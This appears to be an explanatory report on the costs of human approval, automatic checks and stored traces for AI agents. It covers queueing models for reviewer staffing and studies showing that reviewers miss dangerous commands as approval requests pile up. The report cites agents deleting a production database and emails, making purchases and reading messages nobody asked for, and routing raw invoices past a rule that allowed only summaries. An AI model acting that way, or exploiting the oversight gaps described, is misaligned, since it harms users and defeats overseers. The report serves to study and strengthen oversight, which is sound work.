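# What safety controls cost in AI systems: human review, output checks and stored traces

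## The three controls and the kinds of cost they bring

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, which let it look things up, change records, run programs or send messages. Organisations that use agents commonly add three safety controls. In human review, people approve some of the agent's actions before they happen. Output checks are automatic tests of what the model writes or is about to do. A trace is a record of each run, which the operator stores so that someone can later work out what happened and why.

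Human review takes up reviewers' limited hours, output checks make someone wait, and stored traces accumulate and can leak. These burdens change differently as the workload grows, so anyone sizing the controls needs to consider them separately.

### One request through an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as repeating three steps: planning, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back, so an operator can put controls between the model's text and the outside world.

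OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an online shop customer who writes "Cancel order 123." An automatic check can screen this message, and the developer chooses whether the main model waits for the result or starts at the same time. Starting at the same time is faster, but the model's work is wasted if the message fails the check.

The model then writes a call to a tool named "cancel_order", with the number 123 as its argument. A check attached to that tool can test whether the order exists and belongs to this customer. This is an output check on a proposed action. The test may be a fixed rule or a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether an input, output or action is acceptable.

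Cancelling an order changes something outside the conversation, so the developer has set the tool to require approval. The harness holds the call back and saves the state of the run. The shop's application shows a member of staff an approval prompt, a request that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses this one action. Once they answer, the same run resumes from the saved state. If the reviewer is at lunch, the application can store the state and pick it up later, but the customer has to wait. The model then writes its answer, and another output check can run on it before the customer reads it or at the same time.

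A control's placement affects what it can catch. In OpenAI's software, the input check covers only the first agent in a chain and the final-answer check covers only the agent that produces the answer, so a consequential tool call in the middle can go unchecked. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Placement also matters for human review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong order number in the detailed steps, and that if the agent asks only after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

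According to *Tracing*, OpenAI's service builds the trace after the turn ends, so the customer can have the answer before the record exists. The trace lists each model response with its input and output, and each tool call with its arguments and, where available, its result. In one recorded example, a turn with two helper agents lasted 97 seconds and contained 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The agents used 252,468 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 2,699 were output.

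An operator can also put all three controls at one point. *Auditable Agents* (2026) draws on Aegis, a program that sits between the model's tool call and its execution. Aegis allows each call, blocks it, or holds it for a human reviewer. It also writes a signed record that nobody can alter without detection. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, not counting the time a person needs to review a held call. The program itself therefore adds very little burden, and the burden comes from the reviewers, slower checks and data that an operator attaches to it.

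### What the controls are for

Human review is meant to stop actions that can't be undone or that need a person's authority. Reid and colleagues mention two such cases: a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database, and an agent built on the OpenClaw software deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director. A person who sees such a command before it runs can refuse it. Output checks are meant to stop harm that is visible in the text or call itself and that occurs too fast or too often for people to catch, such as dangerous instructions, a password in an answer, or a call to a system outside the agent's remit. Stored traces usually help only after the run they record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists their uses as debugging, audit and recovery. Without a trace, the shop cannot tell whether order 123 disappeared because the customer asked or because the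 model misread a number, so it cannot prevent the next such error. Every cost figure should be weighed against these benefits. Ten minutes of review are worthwhile if they save a database, but even a ten-millisecond check is a waste if it never catches anything.

### Terms

*Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) gives simple formulas for latency and throughput. If a request arrives at time t and finishes at time c, its latency is c − t. If N requests finish in a period of length T, throughput is N/T.

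| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Tasks or actions completed per unit of time | The agent finishes 400 customer requests an hour |
| Median latency | The wait that half of all requests stay under | Half of the customers have their answer within 40 seconds |
| p95 latency | The wait that 95% of requests stay under | One customer in twenty waits longer than three minutes |
| False block | A harmless output or action that a check stops | A check stops a refund because the customer's surname resembles a swear word |
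| Miss | A harmful output or action that a check or reviewer lets through | A reviewer approves the cancellation of another customer's order |
| Trace | The stored record of a run: inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and, where available, reasoning | The file that holds everything from "Cancel order 123" to the final answer |
| Reasoning trace | The part of a trace with the text a model writes while working towards its answer | "The customer has two open orders, so I should check which one is 123" |

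Latency should be reported as both a median and a 95th percentile (p95), because either one alone can mislead. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) reports measurements of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Under light load, the median wait for the first token was 0.52 seconds, which suggests a fast service, but the p95 was 12.5 seconds, 24 times as long. When long prompts overloaded the same program, the p95 was only 2.2 times the median, but the service was much slower, with a median wait of 63.3 seconds.

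Rare slow responses matter more with agents because one run contains many waits. If each of 20 steps independently has a 5% chance of being slow, 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) include at least one slow step. Real delays tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but the 5% figure is still the rate per step, not the share of customers affected.

Reid and colleagues describe the reasoning trace as a scratch-pad that the model uses to work through a response, and as one of the best tools available for understanding why an agent acted as it did. They also note that the written reasoning may not match the strategy the model follows. The trace is therefore evidence of why an agent acted, but weaker evidence than the log of the action itself.

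### An invented deployment

Cost calculations need a concrete case. Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent with these figures, all of them assumptions:

- 10,000 runs a day, where a run is everything the agent does for one customer request;
- 20 actions (tool calls) a run, which makes 200,000 actions a day;
- a final answer of 160 tokens at the end of each run, streamed to the customer at 50 tokens a second, so that it takes 3.2 seconds to appear in full.

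Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one run every 8.6 seconds and about 2.3 actions a second. Real customer traffic is uneven, so both rates would be higher in busy hours.

Twenty actions is fairly high for customer service but ordinary for agents that write software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and found that each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. In sessions by its own staff, Anthropic found that the longest unbroken chain of tool calls averaged 21.2 in August 2025, up from 9.8 six months earlier. Simpler tasks need far fewer calls. In the tests in *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for agents, a task took 4.22 calls. Readers whose agents take fewer actions can scale the action counts down in proportion.

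The streaming speed is close to the 52.8 tokens a second that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives for Claude Opus 5, a current model. Such speeds usually leave out the initial wait. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, for instance, starts counting when the first piece of text arrives. The 3.2 seconds also leave out this wait and cover only the streaming.

### Capacity, delay and accumulated data

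Reviewers' time is a fixed daily capacity, and hours left unused on a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. If people reviewed all 200,000 actions the invented retailer's agent takes each day, every second spent per action would add about 56 hours of work a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents execute long chains of actions, and calls for human decisions at defined points instead.

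The useful measure here is utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. At low utilisation, one more review adds almost no delay, but near the limit, waits lengthen steeply. Reid and colleagues name three remedies for a team past its limit: slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones, or adding reviewers. Without these, reviewers may look less carefully. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Reviewers then miss more problems, and the operator won't see that loss on an invoice.

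Delay is different because it affects every request, including the great majority that are harmless. The guard model in *StepGuard* took 0.6 seconds per call, or 2.53 seconds over a typical task, about 7% of the total task time. The same guard on the retailer's 20 actions would add 12 seconds to each run if the agent waited for every check. A second identical server would let more checks run at once, but it would not make any single check faster. Faster checks, fewer checks, or checks that run while the agent does other work would reduce the delay.

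Stored traces accumulate until deletion catches up, so their number depends on the retention period, which is how long the operator keeps each trace. At 10,000 runs a day, a retention period of 30 days means 300,000 traces in storage, and a period of one year means 3.65 million. Unlike a customer's wait, which ends with the run, a trace remains a liability until it is deleted. Sentry's *Data Privacy* states that the company's agent-monitoring integrations collect prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results by default, so the traces include whatever customers typed, which can be sensitive. The cost includes both disk space and exposure, meaning the chance that the data reaches someone who should not have it and the harm if it does.

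### Why the costs do not add up to one number

Human review and stored traces cost money, in reviewers' wages and storage fees. The controls also bring burdens that have no set price, and converting those into money to get a single total could be misleading.

Even costs measured in the same unit are hard to compare. Twelve seconds on each of 10,000 runs a day adds up to 33 hours of customers' waiting, but those hours are not worth the same as 33 hours of a reviewer's work. They are made up of short waits by different people, which may matter very little if the agent works through a backlog overnight, or a good deal if customers give up and leave. Exposure is even harder to compare, because it is a small and poorly known probability multiplied by a harm that falls largely on the customers in the traces, while the retailer benefits from keeping the traces.

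Reducing one cost of a control can increase another, so an operator has to compare them. In the tests of *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard model that gave a reason with its verdict took 1.57 seconds per step, while a simpler one that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" took 0.15 seconds. But when the simpler guard sends a case to a person, that person has to go through the whole context by hand. Over the retailer's 200,000 daily actions, the extra 1.42 seconds per action adds about 79 hours of waiting. If 1% of actions go to a reviewer and a written reason saves two minutes on each, the slower guard saves about 67 hours of review a day. This comparison leaves aside which guard catches more, and someone still has to decide how much an hour of a customer's time counts relative to an hour of a reviewer's.

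Businesses settle such questions all the time, and an operator who picks either guard has set an exchange rate, even if nobody wrote it down. That rate is a judgement about how much weight to give different people's time and risk, and two sensible operators can differ on it. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe controls for a similar reason. The same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, so they leave the weighing to the organisation that deploys the agent. A cost report should list reviewer hours, seconds of delay (median and p95) and stored traces with their retention period separately, and any total should come with the rates used to calculate it.

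## How many reviewers are needed and how long work waits

People who review an agent's actions need enough hours for the work, plus some spare time because approval requests arrive at irregular intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate both. People usually apply it to call centres, hospitals and computer networks, but it also fits approval queues, where requests arrive and wait for a reviewer.

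### Sizing the team

The operator has to measure how many items arrive per hour, how long a review takes on average, and how much review times vary. The software that shows the approval prompts can supply these figures if it logs when each item joined the queue, when a reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided. Review time runs from opening to decision. An operator who includes time in the queue counts waiting as work and will overestimate the staff needed. It's best to count arrivals hourly, since a daily average hides the busy periods.

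Arrivals and mean review time give the utilisation, which Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, defines as

ρ = λ × E[S] / s

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour, E[S] the mean review time in hours and s the number of reviewers. If ρ is below 1, the team keeps up in the long run. At 1 or above, the queue grows without limit.

Suppose the invented retailer had people review all 200,000 of its agent's daily actions, at 30 seconds each. That is about 1,667 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 208 people for eight hours with no idle time. At 80% utilisation, each person reviews for 6.4 hours a day, so the retailer needs about 260 reviewers at work each day. If the shop runs all week and its staff work five days, it needs to employ about 365 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness. Even if a reviewer were always free, each run would stop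 20 times for 30 seconds, so customers would wait ten minutes longer for every request.

Few operators would pay for this, so most will send only some actions to people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) covers this case by multiplying the arrival rate by the share of decisions that go to a person. If the retailer sent about 1% of its actions to people, say 240 an hour over an eight-hour day, and each of these harder cases took two minutes, the reviews would take 64 hours of work a day. Ten reviewers could do this at 80% utilisation.

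### Why waits lengthen before reviewers run out of time

If one of these ten reviewers has her own queue and receives 24 items an hour, she is busy for 48 minutes of each hour. Items still have to wait when, for example, four arrive together, because her 12 free minutes come when nothing has arrived.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate the average wait before a review begins with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result from the 1930s:

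wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long, and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The formula assumes that items arrive at random and independently of each other.

The formula follows from what a new item has to wait for, which is the review in progress, if there is one, and then the items ahead of it. A review is in progress with probability ρ, and the time left on it averages (1 + c²)/2 times the mean review time. With c² = 1, this average is the full two minutes rather than one, because an item that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long review than in a short one.

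Little's law gives the average number of items ahead in the queue, which equals the arrival rate times the average wait. John Little proved the law in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) reviews its history. *Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) describes it as a link between an average over time (how many are there) and an average over customers (how long each one waits). The law holds for any pattern of review times. If the average wait is W, then λW items are waiting on average, and reviewing them takes λW × E[S], which for a single reviewer is ρW. The wait is therefore ρ times the remaining review time, plus ρW. Solving for W puts 1 − ρ in the denominator, which is why waits rise steeply near full utilisation.

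With two-minute reviews and c² = 1, the average wait is 8 minutes at 80% utilisation, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the reviewer but makes the average wait almost five times as long.

More variation in review times lengthens the wait even if the average review time stays the same. Suppose nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven. The mean is two minutes, but c² is 2.25, and the wait at 80% utilisation rises from 8 minutes to 13. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would be 4 minutes. An operator who knows only the mean review time can therefore be wrong about the wait by a factor of three.

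These are averages, and some items wait much longer. With exponentially distributed review times and 80% utilisation, the median wait is just under 5 minutes, but 5% of items wait more than about 28 minutes.

Arrivals can also vary more than the formula assumes, for instance when an overnight job releases its approval requests all at once. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend the Kingman approximation for such cases. It replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, calculated the same way as c². If that measure is 4, the 8-minute wait becomes 20 minutes. The approximation is most accurate close to full utilisation, where the wait matters most.

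### One queue for the whole team

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula describes a single server, so the waits above apply to a reviewer with a private queue. Ten reviewers who share one queue do much better. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain why: with private queues, one reviewer can sit idle while items pile up in front of another, and a shared queue rules this out. For exponential review times, they give the average wait as

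wait = C × mean review time / (s × (1 − ρ))

where C is the probability that an arriving item finds every reviewer busy. It comes from the Erlang C formula. If a = λ × E[S] is the average number of busy reviewers, then

C = (aˢ/s!) / [(1 − ρ) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)!) + aˢ/s!]

For two-minute reviews, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Utilisation | Average wait, private queues | Average wait, ten reviewers with one queue |
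|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 3 minutes 18 seconds |

At 80% utilisation, 59% of the items in the shared queue don't wait at all. The 95th-percentile wait falls from 28 minutes to about 2, and the retailer doesn't have to hire anyone.

Bartolucci and Vivo simplify in another way, by modelling the whole team as one very fast server. For ten reviewers at 80% utilisation, this gives an average wait of 48 seconds, about twice the correct figure. It also implies that a review takes 12 seconds, when each item occupies one person for two minutes. The simplification is good enough to show how load and variation affect a queue, but an operator setting staffing levels should use the Erlang C formula.

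Large teams can also run closer to full utilisation than small ones. The rule that van Leeuwaarden and colleagues discuss is to take the average number of busy reviewers, a, and add a margin proportional to its square root:

s = a + β√a

The operator chooses β according to how much waiting is acceptable. If the retailer reviewed everything and its traffic were even around the clock, about 69 reviewers would be busy at any moment. With β = 1, it would need 78 reviewers on duty, who would be busy 89% of the time. About one action in five would wait, and the average wait would be less than a second. Three shifts of 78 make 234 people a day, compared with 260 under the 80% rule. That rule is a convention, and it is rather cautious for a team of this size.

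The saving depends on any reviewer being able to take any item. If only two people may approve large refunds, they are a team of two, whatever the size of the department. At 80% utilisation and two minutes per review, a refund would wait 3.6 minutes on average, nearly nine times as long as an item in the queue shared by ten reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the limit is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists. The operator should calculate utilisation for that group separately, because the average for the department will look fine.

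### When AI drafts make the queue longer

So far the time per item has been fixed. *Queue & AI* is mainly about a team that can change it by letting an AI system draft work that people used to do. At the retailer, the system might draft answers to complaints.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, drafting takes the team almost no time, and a person spends half an hour checking the draft. In 15% of cases, an error escapes the check and comes back to the same team later as rework, such as a correction or an escalation. Their figures imply that each of these cases takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to fix. The average time per task is then 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%. But most tasks take half an hour and some take nearly three hours, so c² rises to 1.25.

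If tasks arrive at an average of 0.5 an hour, the average wait is 0.55 hours when people work by hand and about 0.71 hours when they use AI. AI lowers utilisation from 50% to 42.5%, which by itself would shorten the queue, but the extra variation outweighs this. Bartolucci and Vivo call the effect the "variance wedge". It disappears under heavier load because the team that works by hand gets close to its limit sooner, and near that limit a small saving in time shortens the wait a lot. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is nearly five hours by hand and just over three with AI.

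The effect is also smaller than it appears, because these waits count only the time before someone starts work on the task. With working time included, a task at the lighter load takes 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI. This example therefore gives little reason to avoid AI drafts, unless the longer wait before anyone looks at a case does harm in itself.

If a team already has more work than it can do, AI relieves it only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand. In the example, review and rework take 0.85 hours and the task takes 1 hour by hand, so AI helps. If each escaped error took 3.5 hours to fix, the total would be 0.5 + 0.15 × 3.5 = 1.025 hours, and AI would add to the overload even though every draft arrived within seconds.

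The team must also use AI for enough of its tasks to stop the queue from growing. With the original figures and 1.1 tasks an hour, that means more than 61% of tasks. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even 100% is not enough. The condition is also reliable only if the record of rework is complete. If complaints about bad answers go to another department, the record will omit the time spent on them, and the AI route will appear to take less work than it does.

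### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo then let reviewers decide how carefully to check each draft. Checking lowers the chance that an error escapes, but it also delays everything else in the queue. A reviewer who weighs the two will check a draft only if the chance that it contains an error is above

π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay that an hour of checking causes, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ is how quickly checking finds errors. When the queue is long, θ rises and so does the threshold. More drafts then go through without a check, and the rest get less time.

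The paper works this out for two mixes of drafts. With the riskier mix, the team has more checking and rework to do, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 40% chance of containing an error gets about 40 minutes of checking under the safer mix but only about 6 minutes under the riskier one, so scrutiny falls when more of the drafts are bad. Reviewers in this model check less because they are making the best use of scarce time, not because they are tired or lazy, so telling them to be more careful would not help much. More capacity or fewer items would lower θ.

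Reviewers can act only on the losses they know about. If their manager counts decisions per hour and never tells them which approvals went wrong, the K they work with in the formula will be lower than the real one, and they will approve more than they should.

These results come from a model rather than field data, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They assume that the quality of the AI drafts stays constant and that longer checking makes escaped errors rarer but no less serious, which they call "a crude simplification". If careful reviewers catch the worst errors first, rework will vary less and work will wait less than the model predicts. An operator can test the model by linking each piece of rework to the task that caused it, but a few weeks of logs will probably understate c², which depends mostly on rare cases that come back late.

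### Capping the work

If overloaded reviewers check less, the queue may look healthy even though the reviews no longer provide protection. To prevent this, Naito (2026) proposes a hard cap in *Flow-by-Flow*. The number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available, so the institution fixes the total time its reviewers spend in each period, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers take items in order, give each one the time it needs, and carry over whatever they haven't finished. In a week with unusually difficult items, they make fewer decisions rather than shorten the reviews.

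Naito would set the cap from operating records. For each type of task, the institution plots daily workload against errors such as wrong approvals and later reversals, and keeps the workload below the level at which errors begin to rise. It then periodically places known bad items, called seeded errors, in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This cap may be lower than the queueing formulas allow, since they don't account for reviewers' attention.

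The cap on reviewers' hours does not limit the backlog, as Naito shows with a short proof. Suppose the retailer caps review at 64 hours a day, enough for 1,920 two-minute reviews, and the agent's requests rise to 2,400 a day. The backlog then grows by 480 items a day and reaches 2,400 after five working days. By Little's law, the wait is the backlog divided by the number of items completed per day, so a new item waits 1.25 working days. After 20 working days, the wait is five working days. The reviews are as careful as before, but by then a customer who wants to cancel an order will already have received the parcel.

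The operator therefore needs a rule for items above the cap. Naito discusses requiring submitters to wait, setting quotas for each submitter, holding lotteries, and accepting a growing backlog. These options suit Naito's subjects (patent offices, courts and scientific journals), which cannot control how much people send them. A company that runs its own agent has an easier solution because it can slow the agent down, as Reid and colleagues suggest, or stop giving it certain tasks.

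Whatever the operator chooses, an action that nobody has reviewed should stay blocked or be refused after a time limit. If the software instead approves unreviewed actions after an hour, the cap still limits the reviewers' workload, but 480 actions a day go ahead without review. Some actions are useless if blocking delays them. For these, the retailer could send the customer straight to a member of staff, but it would then have to count that person's hours too.

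Hiring more reviewers raises the cap, but Naito argues that in a growing system this only delays overload. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the team once postpones overload by 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. Naito describes the framework as uncalibrated theory, and the conclusion fails if the team can grow at the same percentage rate as the work. To keep pace, a company whose agent handles twice as many requests every year would need to double its trained reviewers every year.

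## What happens to review when volume outgrows the reviewers

Queueing models predict that overloaded reviewers check less. Researchers can test this in code review, where software logs every step, including the time of each comment and approval. A programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague examines it. AI tools let programmers submit many more pull requests, but each human review still takes a colleague's time.

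### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a public target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (added to the product) within a year. The company shared its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

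He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output with a difference-in-differences design, staggered because developers started using AI at different times. They measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after that person first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already produced far more than the others. Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. In the main estimate, AI increased output about 1.5 times, and changes that affected the whole company accounted for the rest.

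The figures on review are a weaker kind of evidence. They are totals for one company over time, with no comparison group:

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

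The counts suggest that reviewers each commented about as much as before, even though the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. If volume grew 3.1 times over the same period, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The extra volume went to silent approvals (those without a written comment), which roughly doubled for the median reviewer, and to pull requests that no person reviewed, which rose about ninefold.

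He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues read as a sign of busy reviewers rather than worse code. But the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and the labelled ones may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

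Across the company, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the increase. The overall time fell because fewer pull requests went through the slower human review.

### Whether the code got worse

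A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the changes programmers had to undo or repair. Such a rise would be expected if thinner review had let many more defects through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the seven days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These authors were busier in general, and there was no detectable excess of repairs beyond that.

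He and colleagues call these measures coarse because a reversal or a fix within two weeks captures only faults that someone notices quickly, and the records don't show outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of reversals also falls when the total grows faster than the reversals do. The link between a change and a later fix is loose, because the researchers could not see whether both touched the same files. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but don't rule out a slower decline.

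These data can't exclude a more favourable reading. If half of the human reviews had never caught anything, the company lost little by dropping them, and the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. A company would need to know how many defects each kind of review finds to tell whether the change was a loss or a saving.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in public code repositories. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best. But the study has a similar limitation, because it did not measure code quality, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments.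 Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but not an improvement in the agents.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those made with AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI and to 46% for those made without it. The drop for pull requests made without AI suggests that reviewers had less attention to give to all code, although longer pull requests would also lower the number of comments per line.

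### The approval-prompt experiment

None of these studies planted errors, so they can't show how many bad changes reviewers missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that did. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

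Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

People often call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that reviewers pay less attention to each approval as requests accumulate. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

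The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5%. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Six cases are only weak evidence, but they suggest that commands a classifier misses may also look harmless to people. An operator who places a reviewer behind an automatic check therefore can't assume that the reviewer will catch the usual share of what gets past it.

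Anthropic also published figures on how people use Claude Code in practice. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything.

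### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the article announces that the classifier will replace prompts by default for most individual and team plans. So the company had a commercial reason to publish a comparison in which prompts do badly. It also chose the test commands, and an automatic check will look better if those commands contain dangers it was built to recognise. But a modest bias could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

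The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read each command than a programmer working on a real project. But that programmer also has a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a paper on how software practitioners handle permissions, lists habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving among the reasons for repeated approval. It isn't obvious which way the test environment shifted the result.

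The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence than the experiment. If only one command in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, so a 97% rate could come from reviewers who are too strict. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users engage with some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rate does not show that they are good at spotting danger.

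Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

Reports of damage suggest that users switching off approval prompts is a bigger problem than users answering them badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file-related failures with AI agents and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to be approved automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine,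 but the script can contain anything.

### Independent experiments

Two independent experiments from 2026 found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did, although reviewers still missed a lot.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action themselves stopped 59.6% of these. In another group, a model handled eight safe actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants had fewer prompts to answer, and a larger share of the prompts were for overreaching actions, but they were no stricter and stopped only 53.9%.

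In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the reviewer could see. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on bad requests.

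| Experiment and condition | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full history in time order | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, history linked to the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, person approves every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
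| Yan, model screens first | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause from the table. The bad actions in Yan's experiment included buying $12 of travel insurance that the user had not asked for, which some people may have been happy to buy, while those in Anthropic's were plainly dangerous. But the low catch rate comes from the experiment most like a real approval queue, where bad requests were rare and sessions could be long. Operators should be wary of catch rates from short tests full of errors.

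Hossain and colleagues also found that median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 33.2 seconds with the linked history. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 requests, of which 1% are bad, and the study's catch rates and times carry over. The linked history would then take about 47 more hours of review and stop about 31 more bad actions, or roughly an hour and a half per additional action stopped. That time is well spent if it prevents a deleted database, but not if it prevents an unwanted lounge pass. With the linked history, approval of harmless requests also fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

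A little over a third of the improvement came from showing the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient, and about another third came from adding the user's instructions and the history. Linking the history to the consequence accounted for the rest, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Showing the history in either form makes each decision take about twice as long, so a team already working near capacity would need more reviewers.

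### Whether approval becomes a formality

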